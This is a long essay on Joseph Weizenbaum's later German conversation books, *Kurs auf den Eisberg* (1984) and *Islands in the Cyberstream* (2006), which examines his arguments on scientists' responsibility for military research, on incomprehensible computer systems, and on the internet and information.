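# Joseph Weizenbaum's later German writings: Kurs auf den Eisberg and Islands in the Cyberstream

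## The two books and Weizenbaum's public role in Germany

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot, and then spent about three decades arguing against many of his profession's hopes for computers. English-speaking readers know him mostly for a book he published in 1976. He continued to publish and speak in German until his death, and he set out many of his later views in two books of conversations, *Kurs auf den Eisberg* ("Course for the Iceberg", 1984) and *Wo sind sie, die Inseln der Vernunft im Cyberstrom?* ("Where are they, the islands of reason in the cyberstream?", 2006).

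Weizenbaum came from a Jewish family in Berlin, where his father was a master furrier. When the Nazis took power, he had to leave his grammar school for a Jewish one, where he met the children of poor Jews from Eastern Europe. *Joseph Weizenbaum 1923–2008*, Tina Matzat's (2009) thesis on his life and work, quotes his recollections of those years from the 1984 book. His father's friends assured one another that the Nazi business would pass and was in any case directed only at the Eastern Jews. Even as a boy, he sensed that this came close to consent. In January 1936 the family left for the United States and settled in Detroit. He studied mathematics there, helped build a computer at Wayne University, worked for General Electric on a system for the Bank of America, and joined MIT in 1963.

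Between 1964 and 1966 Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, which let a person type sentences to a computer and get replies in ordinary language. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school. It turned the user's sentences into questions or asked the user to go on. His secretary knew that the program understood nothing, but she still asked him to leave the room while she was using it. Some psychotherapists thought he had built a machine for therapy. These reactions alarmed him and became the starting point of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Its central claim is that we should ask whether computers ought to do something, not only whether they can. Weizenbaum concludes that we "ought not now give computers tasks that demand wisdom", in a passage that the philosopher Rafael Capurro quotes in *100 Jahre Joseph Weizenbaum* (2022), a centenary issue of FIfF-Kommunikation.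 The book also attacks what he called the imperialism of instrumental reason, meaning reasoning in which only arguments about means to an end count. He took the idea from the philosopher Max Horkheimer.

Suhrkamp published a fifteenth German edition of the book in 2020. The historian Philipp Sarasin (2022), in *Schlecht gealtert* ("Badly aged"), thinks the book has lasted better than it deserves. Weizenbaum writes that very short contact with a simple program could induce delusional thinking in quite normal people, but Sarasin points out that he never supplies the evidence. This gap is serious because the story of the secretary is not enough to support the claim. A person may want privacy at a keyboard without believing that anybody is at the other end. Sarasin also complains that Weizenbaum wrote of "the computer" as if there were only one kind, just when small personal machines were about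 to appear.

### How the two books came about

According to its library record, *Kurs auf den Eisberg* (1984) began as a taped conversation between Weizenbaum and the book's publisher, Bernhard Moosbrugger of Pendo in Zürich, and the two extended and corrected the transcript at later meetings. The book is small, at 136 pages. Judging by the page numbers in Matzat's notes, Weizenbaum's account of his life reaches ELIZA by about page fifteen. The original subtitle was "or only a miracle will save us, says the computer expert", and *Der Spiegel* echoed it in October 1984 with an article headed "Waiting for miracles".

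Three years later the Munich publisher Piper issued a licensed edition, *Kurs auf den Eisberg* (1987), also of 136 pages. The text probably changed little, but the new subtitle was "the responsibility of the individual and the dictatorship of technology". It emphasized the reader's duty, whereas the first subtitle had suggested waiting for rescue. Weizenbaum was still speaking on "the responsibility of the individual" when Matzat first heard him lecture, in Potsdam in October 2005.

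*The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, an interview by Bernhard Pörksen with a short sketch of Weizenbaum's career, describes *Kurs auf den Eisberg* as being about the close tie between the military and computer research and the promises of artificial intelligence. In Universität Hamburg's *Ehrendoktor Joseph Weizenbaum* (2003), Klaus Brunnstein and Horst Oberquelle recall that Weizenbaum said he wanted to talk *Tacheles* (speak bluntly) in the book. They add that politically minded readers discussed it a good deal during the German dispute over new nuclear missiles, but that its effect remained local and hardly compares with that of his 1976 book. Their modest assessment is easier to trust because they were admirers writing to honour him.

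Other German books followed. Weizenbaum argued with the information scientist Klaus Haefner in *Sind Computer die besseren Menschen?* (1990), and Suhrkamp collected his speeches in *Computermacht und Gesellschaft* (2001). The Kreisky Forum (2019), a venue for political debate in Vienna, also lists *Wer erfindet die Computermythen?* ("Who invents the computer myths?"), which he wrote with the Munich journalist Gunna Wendt.

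Weizenbaum worked with Wendt again on the 2006 book, which Herder published in Freiburg when Weizenbaum was 83. Its subtitle refers to "ways out of the programmed society". Litwin Books published the English edition, *Islands in the Cyberstream* (Weizenbaum and Wendt, 2015), in October 2015, seven years after his death, in a translation by Benjamin Fasching-Gray. The publisher describes the 170-page book as an extended interview. The English title drops "of reason" from "islands of reason" and moves reason to the subtitle, "Seeking Havens of Reason in a Programmed Society". In Weizenbaum's usage, an "island of reason" is a person who uses reason to act morally when the people around them do not. A reader's review, House of Ethics' *Islands in the Cyberstream*, points out this change in wording first.

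Both books consist of talk, which suited Weizenbaum. Thomas Barthel, who founded a computing advice centre for workers and consumers with his help, recalls in FIfF-Kommunikation that Weizenbaum cited George Orwell on the duty to put the simplest truths in the simplest words. People from ordinary workplaces came to hear him and understood him. Conversation also let him connect his arguments to his life. In the 2006 book he tells Wendt that he arrived in Detroit without English and saw that he could either fit in as fast as possible or stay different and make use of it. He chose to stay different. He found that mathematics required little language, and he had also fallen in love with the mathematics teacher. His choice to stay different gives some context for his later description of himself as a "dissident".

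The drawback of the interview format is that the interviewer doesn't have to challenge Weizenbaum. The media theorist Geert Lovink, in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Weizenbaum and the Society of the Query* (2007), reports that several customers reviewing the 2006 book on Amazon found Wendt's questions uncritical and her contributions polite but superficial. Lovink enjoyed the stories of Berlin and exile, but thought the rest read like a summary of Weizenbaum's earlier criticism. He gives the example of Weizenbaum blaming the poor quality of the internet on the lack of an editor. The book never discusses why the first generation of programmers, to which Weizenbaum belonged, didn't build one in, though this is one of the first things a sceptical interviewer would ask.

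The two men went back over the transcript for the 1984 book, which gave them a chance to reconsider what they had said. As a result, readers cannot tell what Weizenbaum said on tape from what he added later. Both books are good evidence of what he believed, but judging whether he was right usually requires other sources.

### From Hamburg to Berlin

Weizenbaum's public life in Germany began with an invitation that he nearly declined. In 1971 the University of Hamburg was founding its institute of computer science, and Brunnstein went to MIT to ask him to speak at the opening colloquium. Weizenbaum said his German was no longer good enough, so Brunnstein offered to translate the English text. Weizenbaum read the lecture in German that autumn but preferred to take questions in English. *Die Zeit* printed the lecture in January 1972 as "Alptraum Computer" ("Nightmare Computer"), and it already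 contained several ideas from the 1976 book. Barthel, a new student who had worked as a programmer, was in the audience. He had always blamed himself for the errors he could not find in large programs, until he heard Weizenbaum say that nobody can get a complex program free of errors. Barthel says the lecture, and reading Weizenbaum afterwards, changed his daily work.

In the winter of 1979–80 Weizenbaum taught for a term at the Technical University in West Berlin. During his stay he visited the Humboldt University in East Berlin at the invitation of Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski, who dates the visit to seven days after the start of the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Weizenbaum told his hosts that he had come as an American patriot who wanted disarmament, not as a particular friend of East Germany, and that the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov was a hero. His remarks pleased few people. The Technical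 University had begun to prepare an honorary doctorate for him but stopped the procedure, which he took as a punishment. Fuchs-Kittowski later tried to get him one from the Humboldt University, but failed, chiefly because a theologian objected to the "too strong criticism" of the most modern technology in the newly published *Kurs auf den Eisberg*, a book that had only a local effect. By Matzat's account, the Humboldt University did honour him for his eightieth birthday.

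By then Weizenbaum had helped to found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility in the United States, and in 1984 he co-founded its German counterpart, the Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF), a forum of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility. Its first head was Christiane Floyd, the first woman to hold a chair of computer science in Germany. Barthel remembers Weizenbaum telephoning to tell him that he simply had to come to Bonn for the founding. Weizenbaum lectured widely in these years, including in Karlsruhe in 1986, on what individuals can do against the misuse of technology. He was a quick-witted speaker. At a congress in Munich in the late 1980s, Marvin Minsky, his MIT colleague and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said that he dreamed of wiring the contents of large databases into his brain. Weizenbaum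 wished him a long life and said that he himself dreamed of finding a letter in Minsky's desk the day after Minsky's death that read, "I didn't mean it that way."

Weizenbaum retired from MIT in 1988 and moved back to Berlin in 1996, near where he had lived as a child. Floyd, a friend, writes that his American family could not understand why he grew so serious about Germany, of all countries, or why he found such an audience there. After the move, he received honorary doctorates from Bremen in 1998 and Hamburg in 2003, and the Great Cross of Merit of the Federal Republic in 2001.

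In the same year he wrote an essay about the attacks of 11 September, which the Austrian broadcaster ORF published in English in *Terror, Krieg und Technikgläubigkeit* ("Terror, war and faith in technology"). He wants a court to try those responsible, and he denies that American crimes excuse crimes against Americans. But he compares an American war on terrorism to the mafia declaring war on organised crime, and he finds it hard to think of a civil conflict since 1945 in which the United States did not support the forces fighting a legitimate government. This last claim is careless, since Washington backed the government in the Greek civil war, for example. His argument about technology does not depend on it. He argues that people who worship technology turn every problem into a technical one, and that a military solution is a technical solution. It spares them from looking for the causes,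 including their own share in them. He had made the same argument against instrumental reason in 1976, about computer programs rather than war.

Two documentaries made his face familiar: *Weizenbaum. Rebel at Work* (2007) and *Plug & Pray* (2010), which was released after his death. The national radio station Deutschlandfunk interviewed him on his 85th birthday, 8 January 2008. He died on 5 March that year. Since 2017 Berlin has had a Weizenbaum Institute for the study of the networked society, and FIfF has named all its prizes after him.

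### A critic of society

Near the beginning of the 2006 book, Weizenbaum rejects the label that nearly everyone gave him. "I am not a computer critic," he says, calling the term senseless because computers can do nothing with criticism. He describes himself as a critic of society, concerned with the computer's role in it. He had worked with computers all his adult life and called himself "a computer person" in a talk that FIfF reprinted. Christine Fischer, a former member of FIfF's board, describes how the distinction helped her. For years, FIfF's speakers had half apologised for working with computers by day and making speeches against them in the evening, but they had no reason to apologise if their target was society.

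It also answers part of an objection that the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem raised in his 1980 review of the 1976 book. According to Sarasin, Lem wrote that the dangers lay in global structures of power and not in technology, so moral appeals to scientists were a distraction. The Weizenbaum of 2006 hardly disagrees with the first point. The second still applies to him, since he never stopped appealing to individual conscience. A critic of society should also explain who holds power and how they got it, and Sarasin found no such explanation in the 1976 book.

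Weizenbaum did name one holder of power, the military, and he did so as an insider. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* recounts that, while still a professor at MIT, he accused his colleagues of being an "artificial intelligentsia" dependent on military research money. He repeated the charge in the 2006 book. A Slovenian review, *Joseph Weizenbaum* (2008), reports him as saying that Pentagon money flowed to MIT once the Cold War began, and that people there carefully hid the fact that they worked only for military ends. If the reviewer reports him accurately, "only" is an overstatement, because ELIZA came out of MIT in those years and had no obvious military use.

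The historian Zachary Loeb (2021) argues in *The Lamp and the Lighthouse* that Weizenbaum was not a solitary prophet. His evidence is Weizenbaum's letters to Lewis Mumford, the American critic of technology and cities, who read the whole manuscript of *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Mumford also persuaded Weizenbaum that it can matter when a member of the scientific establishment says what humanists have been shouting for ages. In the book, Weizenbaum names several predecessors, among them Hannah Arendt, Jacques Ellul and Horkheimer. Sarasin, also a historian, places him in the same company but is less impressed, because he thinks this sort of criticism of machines was close to common sense by the mid-1970s. Loeb's account seems to me a useful corrective, because Weizenbaum's contribution was to make these criticisms as someone who had built the machines, not to think of them first.

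Loeb does not deny that Weizenbaum felt alone. Colleagues thanked him privately for the 1976 book but kept quiet in public. In January 1984, the year of *Kurs auf den Eisberg*, he asked Mumford which holes in the dam a person with only ten fingers should try to plug. But his letters to Mumford, an American friend, were about a largely American defeat, and that same year he was helping to found FIfF in Germany.

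## What one person can do against the misuse of technology

The title *Kurs auf den Eisberg* likens society to a ship heading for an iceberg, and a crew can still turn such a ship before it hits. The original subtitle, which refers to a miracle, sounds bleaker because nobody can have a duty to perform one. It fits oddly with a book in which Weizenbaum tells scientists to refuse certain work.

Two of Weizenbaum's other remarks make the idea of a miracle less odd. People often asked him whether a computer program could bring peace to the world. Matzat reports from the 1984 book that he disliked the question because it assumes that morality and justice can be calculated. The miracle, then, was not a technical one. In a 1986 speech he also quoted Elie Wiesel, a writer and Auschwitz survivor, who had said that we must believe the impossible to be possible. Weizenbaum applied this to disasters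 as well as rescues. Hardly anyone had thought that Germans would build factories for killing people, but they did. The abolition of American slavery had also seemed impossible, because the Southern economy depended on slaves, yet it came about.

So the "miracle" may be a change that people wrongly think is beyond them, in which case the subtitle suits a book about responsibility. Weizenbaum's comparison with the end of slavery is too optimistic, though. The abolitionists began as a few dreamers in Massachusetts, as he says, but slavery ended only after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people.

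### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Scientists gave Weizenbaum many reasons for doing military research, and he attacked one of them again and again. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. If I refuse this work, somebody equally able will do it.
2. So my refusal will change nothing.
3. I have a duty to refuse only if my refusal changes something.
4. So I may do the work.

People usually leave the third step unspoken. They also rely on it when they call their own refusal a "drop in the sea", another phrase Weizenbaum objects to in the 1984 book.

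He has some doubts about the first step. In Diana ben-Aaron's *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (1985), an interview for MIT's student newspaper, he traces the excuse to the "profoundly false" belief that science follows its own logic and advances regardless of what anybody wants. In a talk that FIfF reprinted, Weizenbaum recalls writing a paper on the influence of computers on society and realising soon afterwards that the title was the wrong way round. He argues that computers became smaller and faster because society wanted them that way, not because of a law of nature, and cites a small rocket from the Second World War with a television camera in its nose. This is a good reply to fatalism about technology as a whole, but it doesn't show that a laboratory will struggle to fill a particular job.

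Weizenbaum's main reply to the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway is that it would justify any crime. In the 1986 speech, he gives the example of a thief who takes a sleeping drunk's money because the next passer-by would take it. The thief may be right that the drunk would have lost the money anyway, but few of us would let the thief keep it. A weapons scientist could answer that theft is wrong to begin with and research is not. That is a fair answer, but it abandons the excuse, because the argument is now about whether the work is wrong, regardless of who else would do it.

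Weizenbaum also holds that a person can refuse for the sake of refusing. He regards the demand that a refusal serve some further purpose as a case of instrumental reason. The University of St Andrews' lecture notes on his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, retell his story of where this demand can lead. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not think a moral objection was enough. They felt they had to offer an alternative, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines.

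Weizenbaum seems to defend only refusals that have a reason. His own is that he doesn't want to be the person who does such a thing, and he denies that he also owes anybody a useful result. Refusing for no reason would be a whim, and somebody could refuse to vaccinate children in the same spirit.

Unlike these two replies, his other two depend on what happens after the refusal. The first is that refusal sets an example. In the 1984 book, he says that if scientists declined to work on tools of mass destruction, they would create a moral atmosphere that encouraged others. He expects most from American scientists, because their rank and security leave them with little to lose. The second concerns the belief that one person can change nothing, which he calls the "illusion of powerlessness". He considers it perhaps the most dangerous illusion a human being can have, because people who believe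 it make it come true.

Both are weaker when the scientist really is replaceable. Suppose a laboratory needs a specialist in missile guidance and has ten equally good applicants. One withdraws without telling anybody why, so the withdrawal sets no example, and the next on the list starts on the same day and does the same work. The belief that withdrawing would change nothing is correct here, so it is wrong to call it an illusion.

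The ten applicants as a group are in a different position. Each is replaceable only because the other nine are willing, and they may be willing because each thinks that refusing is useless. In this sense the belief fulfils itself for the group. One applicant cannot change that by privately changing her mind. She would have to persuade the others, which is why Weizenbaum puts so much weight on speaking out. He came close to conceding the point in a 2007 interview, when he said that everyone should act *as if* the future of the world depended on them, which a person can do while knowing that it doesn't.

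The two replies that ignore results still hold for the lone applicant. They show that being replaceable does not make the work right, but not whether the work is wrong. To decide that, she needs a test of which work to refuse, and Weizenbaum's tests are loose. *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason* (Fuchs-Kittowski, 2023) quotes a minimal rule he proposed at a conference near Vienna in 1979: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". The rule is sound, but it leaves open what people ought not to do. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes discusses two more specific tests. Weizenbaum would reject research that ought to disgust every civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, and research with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee, such as automatic speech recognition. Downes agrees that science needs moral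 limits but finds this part of the argument weaker. His doubt is reasonable, because people differ in what disgusts them, and hardly any important invention has had side effects that its inventors could fully foresee.

### The secret thesis and Herbert Simon

In the 1984 book, Weizenbaum describes how students sometimes asked him to supervise their thesis projects. When he asked what a project was for, they said it was a subsystem of some larger system. When he asked about the larger system, they said it had to do with the Air Force and was strictly secret, so even they were not allowed to know its purpose. He asked them how anyone could work on something without being allowed to know what it was for, and told them he wanted no part in it.

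He adds that he could have made excuses too, such as that he was only correcting the student's language or showing how to do a calculation. He could also have argued that he was replaceable, since another professor would probably have taken the student on. His refusal may well have made no difference to the Air Force. But unlike a quiet withdrawal from a list of applicants, it made a student listen to a question that the secrecy rules discouraged, from a teacher whose opinion counted.

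The students' ignorance is the harder part of the case. A secret Air Force system need not be a weapon. Weizenbaum himself served in the meteorological section of the US Air Force during the war, and a better weather forecast harms nobody by itself. He could not know that these projects were harmful, so his refusal must rest on a different principle, that people should not lend their skill to a purpose they are forbidden to examine. This seems reasonable for a supervisor with a secure post, but it is more difficult to follow for a student who needs the degree.

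In the 2006 book, Weizenbaum quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that America has a representative government and that scientists leave it to elected representatives to decide how their science is used. Weizenbaum calls this an abdication of one's own critical faculties. He compares it with the German scientists of the Third Reich who said that they were only scientists and that the Führer decided. He also says that the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun used to answer questions about responsibility with "That's not my department", but that line comes from a satirical song by Tom Lehrer.

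The comparison with the Third Reich doesn't address Simon's main point, which is that voters can remove their representatives, whereas nobody could vote out Hitler. Simon could also object that nobody elected the scientists, and that a profession able to block whatever it dislikes has considerable power without accountability. But a scientist who declines a job doesn't overrule parliament. An elected government's decision to build a missile doesn't entitle it to any particular engineer's labour, so Simon's argument gives scientists no duty to take part. The argument doesn't show that the work is right either, because elected governments also do wrong, and Weizenbaum had the Vietnam War in mind. Secrecy weakens Simon's position further, because voters cannot judge a system whose purpose the government hides even from the people building it.

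### The speech in Karlsruhe

In July 1986, Weizenbaum presented these arguments to the people they concerned at a Karlsruhe conference on work and information technology, organised by the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German society of computer scientists. The speakers included people from Siemens and the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre. FIfF's journal reprinted his German speech as *Ohne uns geht's nicht weiter* (Weizenbaum, 2021), "It can't go on without us", and the American magazine *Computers and People* (1987) printed a shorter English version.

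Weizenbaum argues that nobody could have developed modern weapon systems without the serious and even enthusiastic help of computer specialists. These specialists therefore share the blame for the danger these weapons pose, and have little right to scold politicians for failing to bring peace. He says that carrying a handsome placard at a demonstration can be a way of avoiding the matter if the demonstrator's daily work helps to make the weapons.

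Weizenbaum then describes a doctoral student's plan. A child sits in front of a screen that shows a kitten and a bear, and tells the kitten to give the bear its ball. The kitten hands it over, and the bear says thank you. The system must understand spoken instructions and change its own program to carry them out. Weizenbaum retells the story with a fighter pilot in place of the child. The pilot's assistant system reports enemy tanks and asks for orders. The pilot tells it to destroy such targets in future without bothering him, and it fires the missiles. The American military was planning just such an assistant under its Strategic Computing Initiative, a research programme worth about 600 million dollars. Weizenbaum says the distance between the kitten and a young man burning to death is astronomical, and that it allows researchers to stop asking what they are doing.

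Weizenbaum knew from experience how easily a designer can overlook the social effects of technology. When ben-Aaron asked whether he had worried about them while designing the Bank of America's computer system, he answered, "Not in the slightest". The technical problems were hard, and he was having too much fun to worry about social effects.

The student might object that he had no Pentagon money, had perhaps never heard of the programme and could not know how others would use his results. Weizenbaum replies that the military takes up every technical result it can use, so anyone who claims that a result is safe from it must prove this. By the same standard, his own ELIZA would need a defence. He also grants that a state needs an army as a city needs a fire brigade, and that a technology is not inhuman merely because an army adopts it. His argument therefore proves less than he wants, since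 it supports a duty to ask about the uses of one's work, which is much weaker than a duty to stop.

Weizenbaum wants his listeners to go from questioning their work to stopping it, so he has them imagine doing the final act themselves. He asks a colleague whose computers help to design hydrogen bombs to picture the dying people of Hiroshima. If the colleague could not do that to them with his own hands, Weizenbaum says, he must give up the work. This test works well against euphemism, but it is an unreliable guide to right and wrong. Many people could not bring themselves to amputate a leg but are glad that surgeons do it, and a cruel person would pass the test easily. The colleague might also believe that only such bombs keep the peace. Weizenbaum says the two of them could discuss that, but he leaves the question unanswered, although it was central for many defenders of nuclear weapons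 in 1986.

Weizenbaum treats powerlessness more carefully. He calls the belief in it the most widespread mental illness of the time, and he expects his listeners to object that refusal is useless unless everybody joins in. He replies that effectiveness is a matter of degree. A strike by all scientists would certainly count, but so would waking up some students, or encouraging people who already half agree and drawing courage from them in turn. The version in *Computers and People* includes the line "Courage, like fear, is catching!" and ends by saying that each of us must believe "it cannot be done without me". Taken literally, this is false of almost everybody. It is true of "us", the word used in the speech's title, but Weizenbaum gives no argument for moving from "us" to "me".

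The magazine Science for the People (1986) reported that scientists in universities and industry were boycotting the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The government found other researchers and continued the programme, so the boycott fell far short of a general strike, but a public refusal like this can set an example. Weizenbaum was too hopeful about other professions. He told ben-Aaron that most American doctors would refuse to do research on germ warfare, though the United States had found enough scientists to run a biological weapons programme until 1969.

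Fuchs-Kittowski makes a larger claim for Weizenbaum's own influence. When the World Council of Churches met at MIT, Weizenbaum warned the delegates about the weapons people were designing there. According to Fuchs-Kittowski, this led the council to take up disarmament seriously for the first time, though it had been calling for nuclear disarmament since the 1950s. The warning also impressed a young theologian from Leipzig. In October 1989 he supported the conductor Kurt Masur, whose appeal for non-violence helped keep the Leipzig demonstrations peaceful. Fuchs-Kittowski was Weizenbaum's friend, and his account has too many steps to be strong evidence of influence. Still, Weizenbaum said he was aiming for modest effects, and influencing one listener who acted ten years later would be one.

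But an employer can also make use of an employee's refusal. In the 2006 book, Weizenbaum describes himself as something of a fig leaf at MIT. The institute kept him out of military projects and could point to him as proof that it tolerated dissent.

### Systems that nobody answers for

Weizenbaum thought that scientists working on large computer systems often could not find out what their work was for. He described in *Die Zeit* in 1972 how this happens. Teams put a large program together over many years, and by the time it goes into use, most of the early programmers have left and nobody who remains understands the whole. The program makes decisions by rules that nobody knows, and nobody dares to change it much for fear of bringing it to a halt. His examples included the systems that chose targets in Vietnam. In the 2006 book he says that most large global systems, such as those of the military,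 have become impossible to understand because the history of their development is lost.

Weizenbaum's father used to settle arguments by saying "It is written". Weizenbaum wrote in 1972 that a reader can imagine the author of a text and agree or disagree with him. The Pentagon's systems have no author in this sense, so there is nobody to disagree with, and responsibility has "evaporated". Rosenberg's MIT master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), similarly concludes that people who cannot understand a system have to trust it. *The Limits of Computation*, an article from the Weizenbaum Institute, connects this to powerlessness by quoting Weizenbaum on ordinary people who feel that they live "in the interstices of a gigantic system". Their feeling has a real cause, and it is harder to dismiss as an illusion than a well-placed MIT scientist's excuse that he is powerless.

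By 2002 Weizenbaum expected matters to get worse. Newer kinds of computer learned from examples of solved problems and developed their own software, so in complex cases nobody could trace how they reached a result. Users could only check whether a result looked plausible, and he doubted this was enough for responsible use.

His main example in the 2006 book is the Iranian airliner that the US Navy shot down over the Persian Gulf in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew of an American warship mistook it for an attacking aircraft, and one man had no time to reflect before deciding whether to fire. Weizenbaum says the lesson drawn was to automate the decision and remove the human being from the system, rather than to abolish the order to fire. His account of the lesson is doubtful, because the Navy's inquiry found that the ship's equipment had worked and that the crew had misread it under stress,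 and it recommended better displays and training.

The case doesn't show responsibility disappearing into a machine either, since everyone knew who the captain was. The Navy did not court-martial him, and he later received a medal. People decided not to hold anyone to account, and the complexity of the system had little to do with that decision. The case better fits another remark of Weizenbaum's. In his 2001 collection, he says that society has learned to distribute responsibility so that nobody has it, and that responsibility is a social question, not a technical one.

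If he is right about that, people remain responsible even when the history has been lost. A general who relies on a program that he knows no one understands is responsible for relying on it. The programmers are responsible for telling him what it cannot do, a duty Weizenbaum himself assigns to computer scientists. It is also best to refuse early. In a passage from the 1976 book that the online magazine Edge reprints, he warns that bringing computers into a complex activity "may constitute an irreversible commitment", because nobody can later remove them without wrecking the whole.

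### Islands of reason

In the 2006 book, Weizenbaum gives a more personal answer. He puts his hope in "islands of reason", people who act morally when others do not. They need not be experts, and he thinks their goodness makes them quite easy to recognise in a crowd. He also thinks the islands need bridges, which books and journalism should provide. He doesn't want anyone to idolise the islands, because people who worship idols end up conforming.

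Weizenbaum explains the idea with a German television film, *Drei Tage im April* ("Three Days in April"). In April 1945 a train bound for a concentration camp is stranded at a country station, with people dying in the locked wagons. Each villager finds a reason why they cannot help. Then a girl who has been through the Hitler Youth like the others finds the courage to do something. Another woman follows her, and then another. Weizenbaum concludes that there will never be a bridge without a first island.

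The villagers' excuse differs from that of the weapons scientist, who says that somebody else will do the harm anyway. In the village nobody else is helping, so the first person to help is not replaceable, and what she does for one prisoner matters to that prisoner even if no one follows her. The film is therefore a strong answer to people who think they can do nothing, but not to the applicant in the missile laboratory. The second woman comes because a scriptwriter decided she would, so her arrival doesn't show that real people would follow.

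In his review for the Institute of Network Cultures, Lovink doubts that later generations will discover these islands. He argues that they want everything at once, while finding things by chance takes time, so people may have to build the islands themselves, probably in digital form. He treats the islands as places one might come across while searching, but for Weizenbaum they are people, and a person becomes one by acting. Most people get their chance to act in small situations. Weizenbaum wrote in a 2007 article for FIfF that civil courage takes the most effort there, when we are worried about our careers or about what our superiors will think, and that it is a painful mistake to think it belongs only to world-shaking events.

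## The internet, information and the art of asking questions

People who refuse to conform have to judge for themselves what is true. Weizenbaum feared that many people were leaving this judgement to the internet. He thought people used the word "information" carelessly. In the 2006 book he says that the signals inside a computer become information only when somebody interprets them, which takes mental work.

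Matzat quotes an example from Weizenbaum's 2001 collection. A computer displays the words "it will rain tomorrow". A person reads this as a weather forecast, but the computer doesn't know that it will rain, just as it doesn't get wet when it simulates rain. In a 2007 interview, he added that people interpret signals in light of their life story. A farmer who reads the forecast may hurry to bring in the hay, while a child may worry about a birthday party.

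Matzat connects this with Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, but Shannon used the word differently. In his theory, a message with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so less probable messages carry more. If it rains on one day in eight, the message "rain tomorrow" carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whether or not anybody reads it. In this sense computers are full of information. Shannon deliberately left out meaning, because an engineer can build a good telephone line without knowing what people will say on it. Weizenbaum was talking about meaning, so the two men don't contradict each other. His statement that computers hold no information is partly a decision about how to use the word. The more substantial part of his claim is that people with different knowledge find different meanings in the same text.

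### Asking a good question

If the internet holds only signals, its users have to supply the knowledge needed to ask a good question and interpret the answer. In *Das Verschwinden des Computers* ("The disappearance of the computer"), a lecture he gave in Ulm in May 2001, Weizenbaum compares a good question to a physics experiment. Physicists who design an experiment must already know a great deal, including what form the answer will take (a number such as 17, or something as complex as an architect's drawing) and what they want to do with it.

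Weizenbaum says he once wanted to mention the First World War battle of Passchendaele in a talk, but searched for it online and found nothing. Then he remembered that a British general called Haig had planned it, looked him up and found five lines that mentioned the battle. He concludes that the internet in a sense destroys history, because people come to think that whatever isn't on it doesn't exist. He could imagine the First World War vanishing from memory within fifty years.

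The story supports his point about questions better than it supports his prediction. He found the five lines only because he already knew about Haig. But anyone can now read long accounts of Passchendaele online, including on Wikipedia, which was a few months old when he spoke. Andrea Knaut and Stefan Ullrich, who comment on the lecture in FIfF's reprint, first suppose that Wikipedia would have made him less gloomy, but then think of fake news and decide that it probably wouldn't have.

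The story also shows that people needn't start with a good question. Weizenbaum's first search failed, but he thought again and his second one worked. A beginner can do the same, using words from each page in the next search. Many searches need no art. Lovink mentions telephone numbers, opening times and flight details in *The society of the query and the Googlization of our lives* (2008), a longer version of his review of the 2006 book. Weizenbaum's demand makes more sense for somebody who wants to know whether a drug is safe and has to tell a sound trial from an advertisement.

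Weizenbaum objected to the belief that the internet will answer anything. In the 2006 book, he says that the internet encourages people to see it as a Delphic oracle, but that it isn't a vending machine that delivers what they want when they put in a coin. Lovink's shorter review for the Institute of Network Cultures adds that class, race and gender can stop people from even getting as far as asking a question. The oracle is a better comparison than Weizenbaum may have intended, because even its true answers could be misinterpreted. According to Herodotus, King Croesus was told at Delphi that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked Persia. He assumed this meant the Persian empire, attacked, and destroyed his own.

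### Nonsense, gold mines and pearls

Weizenbaum had a low opinion of most of what people find online. In the 2006 book, he says it seems almost a law of nature that every mass medium produces 95 per cent nonsense. He had not measured this, which would have required deciding what counts as nonsense and whether to count pages, words or hours of viewing. The science-fiction writer Theodore Sturgeon had said much the same about everything, with a figure of 90 per cent, but he was defending science fiction. If most of every genre is bad, the bad books in one genre are no reason to single it out. Likewise, if television is also 95 per cent nonsense, his figure is no reason to think worse of the internet than of television.

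Weizenbaum usually compared the internet to television. In a 1996 lecture he asked what beings elsewhere in the universe would think of us if they could receive our programmes, and feared that much of the internet was no better. The 2006 book also compares the internet to CB radio, the short-range radio on which lorry drivers and hobbyists talked to whoever was listening, until the fashion passed. Another comparison, which the book's Slovenian reviewer picks out, is to messages in bottles, one of which may some day mean something to the person who finds it. Weizenbaum argues that letting everybody publish doesn't produce knowledge, and neither does retrieving things at random.

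But the internet, unlike a sea full of bottles, has search engines. A reader who uses one to look for the good 5 per cent may never see most of the rest, so the amount of nonsense matters less than whether people can find what they need and recognise it.

Weizenbaum's complaint was older than the web. *Der Spiegel's 1987 interview with Joseph Weizenbaum*, an English translation of a debate with Haefner, is headlined "It is an explosion of nonsense". He later said something similar about the "knowledge explosion" in science, arguing that universities force students and young professors to write whether or not they have anything to say, so many texts go unread. In 2000 he said there were also texts that nobody had written, because programs at MIT searched for material on a topic and put it together.

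His point about access was easier to check. In the 1996 lecture he described the members of the "information society" as people with an internet connection and a credit card, or at least a bank account. Most of humanity had neither, and he called this undemocratic. In the 2006 book he added that the language of the web is English, which well over half the world doesn't speak. The Slovenian reviewer wrote that only about a fifth of humanity could then afford to go online. Most people have since gained access, many of them by phone and in their own language, so this part of his criticism is more dated than the rest.

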